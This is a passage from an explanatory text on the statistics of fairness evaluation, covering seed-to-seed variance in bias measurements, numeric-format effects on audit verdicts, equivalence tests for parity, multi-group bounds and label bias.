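Late epochs can substitute for repeated runs only if there is a long late phase in which the model has stopped improving but its gap still fluctuates. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with large batches or small learning steps hadn't reached the usual performance after 300 epochs. Suppose a model's gap falls steadily from 12 points to 8 between epochs 100 and 300, and every new run would also end at 8. The epochs would show a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, although the runs don't differ at all. Epochs can also understate the variation between runs. If the learning steps gradually shrink during training, late epochs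 may barely change the model, even if another run would have ended with a different gap.

Epochs also can't show what would happen with different training data, because they all use the same records. If D is the training data, the variance between runs has two parts:

Var(gap) = E[Var(gap | D)] + Var(E[gap | D])

The first term is the average variance between runs on the same data, and the second is the variance caused by drawing new data. At best, the epochs estimate the first term for one dataset. If data order produces a standard deviation of 2 points and new training data produces one of 3, the total is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points, but the epochs would show only 2. Ganesh and colleagues' test used a single data split, so it couldn't detect this problem.

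Large language models often see most of their training text only once, so they have no series of late epochs. Researchers can instead use checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 language models with a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary more between runs (R² = 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order).

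This helps identify noisy benchmarks, but it doesn't establish that the two spreads are equal. Heineman and colleagues averaged each run's last checkpoints before comparing runs, so their measure of variation between runs leaves out most of the fluctuation within each run. If fluctuation among late checkpoints accounted for all the variation between runs, these averages would be nearly identical. Their benchmarks also measured general ability, not differences between groups. Outsiders often can't try the method because developers seldom release intermediate checkpoints, according to *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022).

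### What repeated training of language models has found

A few teams have done the repeated runs. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times from scratch, changing only the initial weights and the data order. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. They released all 25 models so that other researchers could study the variation without repeating the training.

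They used the models to study gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. For 60 occupations, they measured how strongly each model's choices between "he" and "she" correlated with the proportions of men and women in that occupation in the United States. The correlation, which would be zero if there were no link, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, while accuracy stayed near 62.6%. Someone with only one of these models could have concluded that BERT relies heavily on occupational stereotypes or hardly at all.

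Sellam and colleagues then tested a mitigation method that swaps male and female pronouns in the training text. Continuing to train each model on the altered text reduced the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). They also trained 25 new models entirely on altered text, which gave a lower average of 0.19. Whether this further reduction was significant depended on which sources of chance they counted:

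| What they resampled | p-value for the further reduction |
|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

So even 25 runs can produce a misleadingly confident result if the analysis treats a small test set as the whole population.

When a baseline exists only as one model, a researcher can train the new method several times, calculate an interval for its average result, and report where the baseline's result falls relative to that interval. This compares the new method with that one model, but it doesn't show whether the new method beats the procedure that produced the model, because one model isn't enough to estimate how much that procedure's results vary.

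van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Scores on gender-bias tests varied widely between seeds. The team suspects that the tests are unreliable, because some are small or contain poor questions, and that the models' actual bias differed less. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Training itself also went wrong in two of the ten largest models, which had sudden jumps in training error and unusual accuracy. A developer who could afford only one run at that size might have got one of them.

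Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model for a particular task, costs less to repeat than pretraining. Even so, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases that used three seeds, reports that comparisons over several fine-tuning seeds are rare because of the cost. Repeating only the fine-tuning also leaves out any variation from pretraining.

*Your fairness may vary* shows how this variation can affect claims about model size. It covers 14 language models, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, fine-tuned to detect toxic text. It measures fairness by the gap in error rates between texts that mention a sensitive topic, such as religion, and texts that don't. On one dataset, this gap varied by about 15 points across models, but changing only the seed could move a single model's gap by as much. With one run per model, a difference caused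 by the seed could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size.

Over many seeds, larger models tended to have slightly smaller fairness gaps, with correlations between size and unfairness of −0.36 on one dataset and −0.19 on the other. This is contrary to a 2021 warning by Emily Bender and colleagues that larger models may be more biased. Size accounted for only about 13% and 4% of the variation in unfairness (the squares of the correlations). Both correlations were statistically significant, so varying the seed didn't eliminate the link completely. However, the significance tests counted every run as separate evidence about size, and there were only 14 models. The models also differed in design and training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

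### Borrowing a spread from other runs

A researcher with one run of each system can sometimes judge a difference between them against a spread that someone else has measured. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* provides one for speech recognition. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three levels of audio compression, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in the ethnic gap and compression explained 8.3%. But compression explained 87.5% of the variation in the gap by sex and 90.8% in the gap by age.

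The error rates of models trained with different seeds differed by at most 0.04 points on new recordings from the collection used for training, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the difference in fairness.

The team measured the ethnic gap as the highest group's word error rate minus the lowest group's, divided by the overall rate. Across six seeds, this measure had a standard deviation of 0.108. If each of two systems has only one run, the difference between them has to exceed

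1.96 × √2 × 0.108 = 0.30

to stand out from seed variation at the usual 5% level. With an overall error rate of 10%, that means a difference of 3 percentage points between the two systems' gaps.

Six runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true threshold could be from about 0.2 to 0.7. The team found that the required number of runs changed by more than a factor of two when they used more varied training data, and they advise against using a spread measured in a different setting. A small spread from another model is therefore weak evidence that a single result is stable, but a large spread is a good reason to withhold a general claim until someone repeats the training.

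### Auditing a finished system

An auditor can learn a great deal from a single model if the claims are only about that model. With enough suitable test subjects, the auditor can estimate the model's error rates in each group and put an interval around the difference between groups. The result applies to people like those in the test set and to the cut-off that the auditor used.

An audit of one trained model doesn't show what gap next year's retrained version will have, or whether other models trained on the same data would disfavour the same group. It also can't establish that the developer could have found a fairer model. The arithmetic used to run the model can also affect the measured gap.

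Zhang and Chu studied this by fixing the trained models, test records and cut-offs. They used census data on income and employment, mortgage applications, and hospital records. Their models included logistic regression, a small neural network and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters. They separated two kinds of change:

- **Arithmetic only.** The stored model stayed exactly the same, but the processor rounded numbers differently during the calculation.
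- **Deployment configuration.** The model ran in a lower-precision format, such as the 8-bit format FP8. This could also change the stored weights or the software that ran the model.

Running the 4B model in strict FP32, a precise 32-bit format, changed none of its 204,204 decisions compared with an even more precise reference. TF32, a faster setting, changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both, so which people were affected depended partly on the hardware.

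These changes in arithmetic did not change any verdict under the tests Zhang and Chu had specified in advance, which weighted every record equally. They later weighted the census records to represent the population. One gap then moved from 4.999 percentage points to 5.01 on one processor and 5.03 on the other, just over their 5-point tolerance.

Deployment configurations had larger effects. FP8 changed 3,654 of the 4B model's decisions. For this model and two of the conventional ones, lower-precision configurations changed 6 of 60 pass-or-fail verdicts. All six verdicts were already uncertain, because the 95% intervals for their gaps included the 5-point tolerance. None of the 43 verdicts with intervals entirely on one side of the tolerance changed. Zhang and Chu made this comparison after seeing the results, and they found an exception at a different cut-off, so an interval that excludes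 the tolerance doesn't guarantee a stable verdict.

Retraining the small neural network with a new seed changed 6 of its 60 verdicts, while varying only the arithmetic changed none under the original tests. An auditor who finds the same result on several computers has therefore learned little about how a retrained model would behave.

### Why passing in FP8 doesn't show greater fairness

The verdict changed most clearly for the 24B model. Zhang and Chu used it to predict employment for 20,000 people and compared the results for men and women. Its demographic parity gap was 5.67 percentage points in strict FP32, which failed the test, and 4.17 in FP8, which passed. Its equalized odds gap also fell below the tolerance in FP8. The table shows both gaps in percentage points, along with two further checks.

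| | Strict FP32 | FP8 | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demographic parity gap** | | | |
| At the fixed cut-off | 5.67 | 4.17 | −1.50 (−2.38 to −0.64) |
| Same number of people selected | 5.67 | 5.41 | −0.26 (−0.94 to 0.44) |
| With survey weights | 5.50 | 4.78 | −0.72 (−1.8 to 0.4) |
| **Equalized odds gap** | | | |
| At the fixed cut-off | 5.15 | 3.94 | −1.20 (−2.67 to 0.24) |
| Same number of people selected | 5.15 | 4.81 | −0.33 (−1.52 to 0.94) |
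| With survey weights | 3.53 | 2.71 | −0.82 (−2.7 to 1.1) |

The main problem is that FP8 also raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. Selecting more people can shrink a gap without treating the two groups any better. Zhang and Chu therefore took the 8,948 highest-scoring people in each format, the number that strict FP32 had originally selected. FP8 then failed demographic parity again. It still passed equalized odds, but the data were also consistent with the format making no difference.

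The survey weights weakened the case further. With them, the model already passed equalized odds in strict FP32, and neither change was clearly different from zero. The software that ran the model also contributed, since using the same software with a 16-bit format had already reduced the equalized odds gap to 4.64 points before the switch to FP8.

The 4.17-point gap is still a correct measurement for these records, and an institution that used this FP8 version at this cut-off would need to know it. But Zhang and Chu don't call FP8 fairer, because most of the reduction disappears when both versions select the same number of people.

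### The audit stability protocol

Zhang and Chu propose a protocol for finding out whether an audit's verdict depends on the configuration:

1. Before scoring anyone, the auditor lists the configurations to test, including the deployed one and precise references. The auditor also fixes the groups, weights, tests and intended claim.
2. The auditor checks that each run really uses the stated settings.
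3. The auditor scores all the records at least twice under every configuration.
4. The auditor counts the changed decisions and records the lowest and highest value of each fairness measure, which form its **stability interval**.
5. The auditor classifies each verdict by whether it changes between configurations, and separately by whether the sampling interval includes the tolerance.
6. If the verdict changes, the auditor either judges the deployed configuration alone or narrows the list of permitted ones.

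For the 24B model, the demographic parity gap ranges from 4.17 points in FP8 to 5.67 points in strict FP32, so the verdict depends on the configuration. The sampling interval in strict FP32 is 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the finite test set also makes the verdict uncertain. These sources of uncertainty are separate, so a verdict can be the same on every computer and still be unreliable because the test set includes too few people.

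The auditor has to choose the configurations because a company could otherwise look for one that passes. The stability interval covers only the configurations on the list, and testing more can widen the interval but not narrow it. If a company offers its model only through an online service, outsiders may be unable to verify the settings. Zhang and Chu would record such a configuration as unverified.

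If the auditor can run the model, the extra checks cost much less than retraining. For the 4B model, a million decisions cost about $42 of computing time in strict FP32 and about $6 in the cheapest 16-bit configuration.

### When a fixed model gives different answers

A single language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an auditor who changes a patient's race in a prompt and gets a new recommendation can't assume that race caused the change. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which a clinical system changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical prompts. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

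If changing the patient's race alters no more answers than repeating the prompt does, the number of changes alone is no evidence of bias, but their direction can be. Suppose 87 of 1,000 recommendations change, and 60 become less favourable to black patients while 27 become more favourable. Random variation would rarely produce such an uneven split.

The choice of prompts can affect a result more than the random seed does. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, tested one 7B model on descriptions of Christian and Muslim men and women. Words from their list of stereotypes appeared in 23% of its answers about the worst-affected group when it continued a story, but in only 4% when it wrote a personnel memo. The model would therefore fail a 5% limit on stories and pass it on memos. With fixed wording for each type of prompt,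 changing only the seed moved the worst group's overall rate between 9.4% and 12.5%.

They also report that a different model favoured one of two named people as the likely manager under one sampling setting, but slightly favoured the other when sampling was more random. Each result comes from only 50 answers, so the reversal could be due to chance. Auditors of such a model need to collect repeated answers to each prompt, and should state the type of prompt and the sampling settings in their claim.

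### Wording the claim

The audit of the 24B model, Mistral Small 3.2, supports a claim like this:

> "We ran Mistral Small 3.2 in strict FP32 on 20,000 Californian census records from 2018. At our chosen cut-off, the shares of men and women it predicted to be employed differed by 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 7.0). This exceeds our 5-point limit, but the true gap for similar people could be below it. In FP8, the model predicted that more people were employed, and the measured gap was 4.2 points."

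It doesn't support this one, which would require evidence from other models and a reduction that persisted when both formats selected the same number of people:

> "Language models are biased by sex when they predict employment, and running them in FP8 makes them fairer."

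## Reaching and reporting a verdict

The interval in the Mistral Small 3.2 audit included values above and below the 5-point limit, so the audit did not show whether the model met it. A study of many models can also be inconclusive, so an evaluator needs three possible verdicts: disparity shown, parity shown, and neither shown. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) calls these Fail, Pass and Insufficient Information.

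### Why a non-significant gap doesn't show parity

Many researchers use only two verdicts. They report unfairness if the gap differs significantly from zero and no unfairness if it doesn't. Panero and colleagues come close to this. They write that a model is arguably fair if the intervals for the effects of all sensitive attributes include zero, but they add that this means only that the effects aren't statistically significant.

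An interval can include zero because the gap is small or because the study tested too few people. If a model's true gap is 10 points and the standard error is 6 points, about 61% of studies would find no significant gap. A smaller study would miss it even more often, so a researcher could appear to show fairness by testing fewer people. Huang and Hooker point out the opposite problem in large datasets, where a significance test flags even trivial gaps.

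### The equivalence test

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend a method that drug regulators have long used to check whether two versions of a drug act alike. For a fairness gap with a 5-point tolerance, it works as follows:

1. Fix the tolerance before seeing any results.
2. Estimate the signed gap and its 90% interval, which is roughly the estimate ± 1.645 standard errors.
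3. Declare parity only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5.

The same interval shows a disparity beyond the tolerance if all of it lies above +5 or below −5. In any other case, the verdict is neither.

| 90% interval, in points | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to 5.5 | Neither | The true gap could be zero or more than 5 |
| −1 to 3 | Parity | Every plausible gap is within the tolerance |
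| 6 to 11 | Disparity | Every plausible gap is beyond the tolerance |

A significance test would find no significant gap in the first two rows and so treat them alike.

The method uses a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because it combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. If the true gap is exactly +5, the top of the interval falls below +5 only 5% of the time. The same holds for the bottom of the interval at −5, and the true gap can't be both +5 and −5, so the chance of wrongly declaring parity is at most 5%.

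A gap can differ from zero and still be small enough to ignore. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists this as one of four possible outcomes of running both kinds of test. For example, an interval of 1 to 4 points shows that group A has the higher error rate and that the difference is within the tolerance. An interval of 2 to 8 points also shows that group A has the higher error rate, but not whether the difference exceeds the tolerance.

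Showing parity takes a lot of people. Adapting Lakens's sample-size formula to error rates gives

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / tolerance²

where n is the number of people behind the rate in each group and p is the error rate. With a false positive rate of 20% and a 5-point tolerance, a test of one fixed model needs about 1,100 true negatives per group for an 80% chance of showing parity when the true gap is zero. A typical COMPAS test set in Cooper and colleagues' study had roughly 500 non-white and 300 white true negatives. At a false positive rate of 25%, the 90% interval would be about ±5.2 points, so a single model couldn't have shown parity even with a measured gap of exactly zero.

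The purpose of the audit determines which mistake matters more. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying a violation from screening for one. Certification requires the lower confidence bound to exceed the tolerance, which protects a firm from a false accusation. Screening accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real problems. Huang and Hooker's rule also puts the burden of proof on a firm that wants to pass. If the result is inconclusive, the firm hasn't passed, and the auditor should collect more data or follow a procedure agreed in advance.

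### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance depends on how much harm a gap of a given size does, so no formula can supply it. Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no better basis set the tolerance at the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. That would be a bad rule for fairness, because a developer who tested fewer people from a minority could accept a larger gap.

In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) evaluated their company's system, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or pass the request to a person. They compared one frozen version's recommendations with human reviewers' decisions and set a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men. The 95% interval for the difference was −1.7 to 0.7 points, which would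 show parity even with a tolerance of 2 points.

Race was harder to judge because only 920 of the 7,166 cases had a recorded race. After adjusting for treatment type and the patient's sex, the team found a 95% interval for the gap of −4.7 to 5.5 points and called the result inconclusive. If the estimate is roughly normal, the 90% interval would be about −3.9 to 4.7 points, which the usual equivalence test would count as parity. The evaluator therefore has to choose the confidence level, as well as the tolerance, in advance. The team's caution still seems right, since the error rates were about 7% and a gap of 5 points would mean a much higher error rate for one group.

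### More models don't mean more people

The interval has to include every source of random variation that the claim covers. In the earlier example of 100 models tested on the same people, a mean signed gap of 2 points would seem to show parity if the interval (1.5 to 2.5) reflected only the spread between models. Adding the test-sampling error widens the interval to about −3.5 to 7.5, which shows neither parity nor a disparity.

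For a claim about a learning process, the interval should come from the averages of independent splits, as in a comparison of mitigation methods.

### Several groups

The upward bias in the largest gap grows with the number of groups. Suppose every group has the same true error rate and each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points. The expected difference between the highest and lowest rates is 3.4 points with two groups, 7.0 with five and 9.2 with ten. Lum and colleagues warn that such inflated measures may lead developers to give up more accuracy than necessary.

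*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) uses the largest signed difference between any two groups in order to keep the direction of the largest gap.

Ordinary 90% intervals are enough to claim that every group is within the tolerance, because a single group outside it blocks the claim, but they aren't enough to identify particular groups that exceed it. If 20 independent gaps were all exactly at the tolerance, there would be a 64% chance that at least one wrongly appeared to exceed it.

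Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, solve this with bounds that hold for all groups at once:

1. Resample the test records many times.
2. In each resample, record how far each group's gap moved from its measured value, adjusted for group size, and keep the largest movement.
3. Find the value that 95% of these largest movements stay below, and use it to set a bound for every group. Smaller groups get wider bounds.

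In large samples, there is then a 95% chance that every bound is correct. The method allows for overlapping groups, such as women and women under 25, but it covers only one fixed model.

Cherian and Candès use a weaker guarantee for flagging groups that may need attention, which limits the expected share of false flags. They set this limit at 10% and examined the commercial COMPAS scores of 6,781 defendants, divided by race, sex and age. They looked for groups with a false positive rate at least 5 points above the average. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, so the problem wasn't limited to young black defendants.

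### When metrics disagree

The choice of metric can change which groups are flagged. Cherian and Candès also examined positive predictive value, the fraction of people rated high-risk who did reoffend. By this measure, a high-risk rating was wrong less often for black defendants than for white defendants. They flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for unusually low values.

Huang and Hooker's 2026 study of car insurance shows a similar disagreement between criteria. They analysed the prices that 34 companies quoted for the same driver in different parts of Illinois. Every company failed the first test, which checked whether prices were similar in areas with similar risk. Prices were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas with mostly non-white residents. The second test checked whether a pricing factor was acting as a proxy for race. All 34 companies showed a statistically significant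 effect, but only 16 exceeded the threshold for a substantial one. Huang and Hooker treat the data as an illustration because the data describe areas rather than individual customers.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) offers much weaker evidence. As the cut-off of a face-recognition system rose, the accuracy gap between groups fell from about 17 points to 7, while the false negative gap stayed fairly low. But the groups were people whose names began with different letters, so the result does not measure demographic bias. The study's index of disagreement is also doubtful. In its example table, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The formula still gives a high disagreement score of about 0.9, because it does not adjust for high accuracy being good and high error rates being bad. Replacing accuracy with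 the error rate reduces the score to about 0.02.

Combining errors into one number can also hide disagreement. Selvaraj and colleagues counted wrong approvals and unnecessary referrals as the same kind of error, so two groups could have equal totals even if one got most of the wrong approvals and the other got most of the unnecessary referrals.

An evaluator should therefore choose the main metric and the cut-off in advance, based on which mistakes do the most harm, and report the other metrics as well.

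### A model report

The table below reports an invented evaluation. A national training scheme wants to predict which jobseekers would complete a course, so that it can offer them places. The main harm is refusing someone who would have completed the course, so the main metric is the false negative rate.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Random forests trained on 4,000 of the scheme's records have, on average, a false negative gap within 5 points |
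| Varied | Training records, test subjects and seeds |
| Held fixed | Preprocessing, cut-off and hyperparameters, which the team tuned once on separate records |
| Splits and models | 20 separate blocks of records, with 10 bootstrap models in each (200 models) |
| Each test set | 1,500 women, of whom 900 completed a course; 2,500 men, of whom 1,500 did |
| Denominator | People who completed a course |
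| Mean signed gap, women minus men | +3.1 points (90% interval 2.2 to 4.0) |
| Models with a measured gap beyond 5 points | 25% (90% interval 14% to 36%) |
| False positive gap | +0.4 points (90% interval −0.6 to 1.4) |
| Abstentions | None |
| Selection | The team chose the metric and tolerance in advance and kept every model |
| Verdict | Parity within 5 points for the average gap, but not for individual models |

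The main interval comes from the 20 block averages, which had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The margin is 1.73 × 2.2/√20, or 0.85 points. The multiplier is 1.73 instead of 1.645 because there are only 20 averages.

The report supports the claim about the average, but a quarter of the models had measured gaps beyond the tolerance. Test-sampling error probably explains some of these gaps. The scheme would still need to test its chosen model on enough new people.

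### Reviewing a one-model paper

Suppose an author trains one random forest on COMPAS and tests it on 500 non-white and 300 white defendants who did not reoffend. The false positive rates are 28% and 20%. The author applies a mitigation method, and the rates become 25% and 22%. The author concludes: "COMPAS produces unfair classifiers. Our method removes the unfairness, since the remaining gap is not significant."

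Filling in the report quickly shows that the claims are about a dataset and a method, but the author used one split, trained one model with the method and one without it, and varied nothing else. The paper also gives no tolerance, so the reviewer uses 5 points.

| | Gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forest | +8 | 3 to 13 | Neither, though the direction is clear |
| With the method | +3 | −2 to 8 | Neither |

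The author can still claim that this forest had a higher false positive rate for non-white defendants, and that the measured gap was smaller in the second model. To claim that the second model's true gap is smaller, the author needs an interval for the change in the gap. The author can compute this without retraining, because both models made predictions for the same people.

The claims about COMPAS and about the method require more training runs. Training a model on COMPAS takes so little computing that a reviewer can reasonably ask for more runs. If the author can't provide them, the paper should present the result as a case study of two models. The remaining gap isn't evidence of parity, whether or not the author adds runs.

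### What a stable gap leaves undecided

A gap that persists across hundreds of models and independent splits isn't an accident of training, but its cause is still unknown. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model usually performs unequally across groups whose circumstances differ.

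For example, suppose that 20% of defendants with few previous offences reoffend and 60% of those with many do, whichever group they belong to. A model estimates these probabilities exactly and predicts that everyone with many previous offences will reoffend.

| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Few previous offences | 50 | 80 |
| Many previous offences | 50 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |
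| False negative rate | 10/40 = 25% | 16/28 = 57% |

The model gives the same output for people with the same record, yet the false positive gap is 22 points. More data and more training runs would not change the gap.

Pfohl and colleagues also suggest reweighting the whole population to have the same mix of features as one group and then comparing the error rates. In this example, giving everyone group B's mix of records produces a false positive rate of 11%, so the mix explains the gap. When they compared racial and ethnic groups on census data, recorded features explained more of the performance differences in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance.

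The model may be bad even if the mix explains the gap. A model that flagged only the people with few offences would pass the same check. People may also have good reasons to object to a gap that comes from differences in circumstances, especially if those differences reflect past discrimination. Pfohl and colleagues argue that fairness depends on what people do with a model's predictions and how that affects others. A false positive gap matters differently when a positive prediction leads to prison than when it leads to an offer of help.

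A stable gap near zero can also mislead, because the recorded labels may be biased. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each group reoffend, but the police arrest 36 of them in group A and 20 in group B. A model that predicted every arrest correctly would show no errors and no gap in any run when scored against arrests. Yet it would miss 10% of the people who reoffended in group A and 50% in group B. Pfohl and colleagues note that nobody can detect this kind of error from the observed data without knowing how the bias arose. An evaluator would need evidence from outside the dataset, such as surveys of crimes that never led to an arrest.
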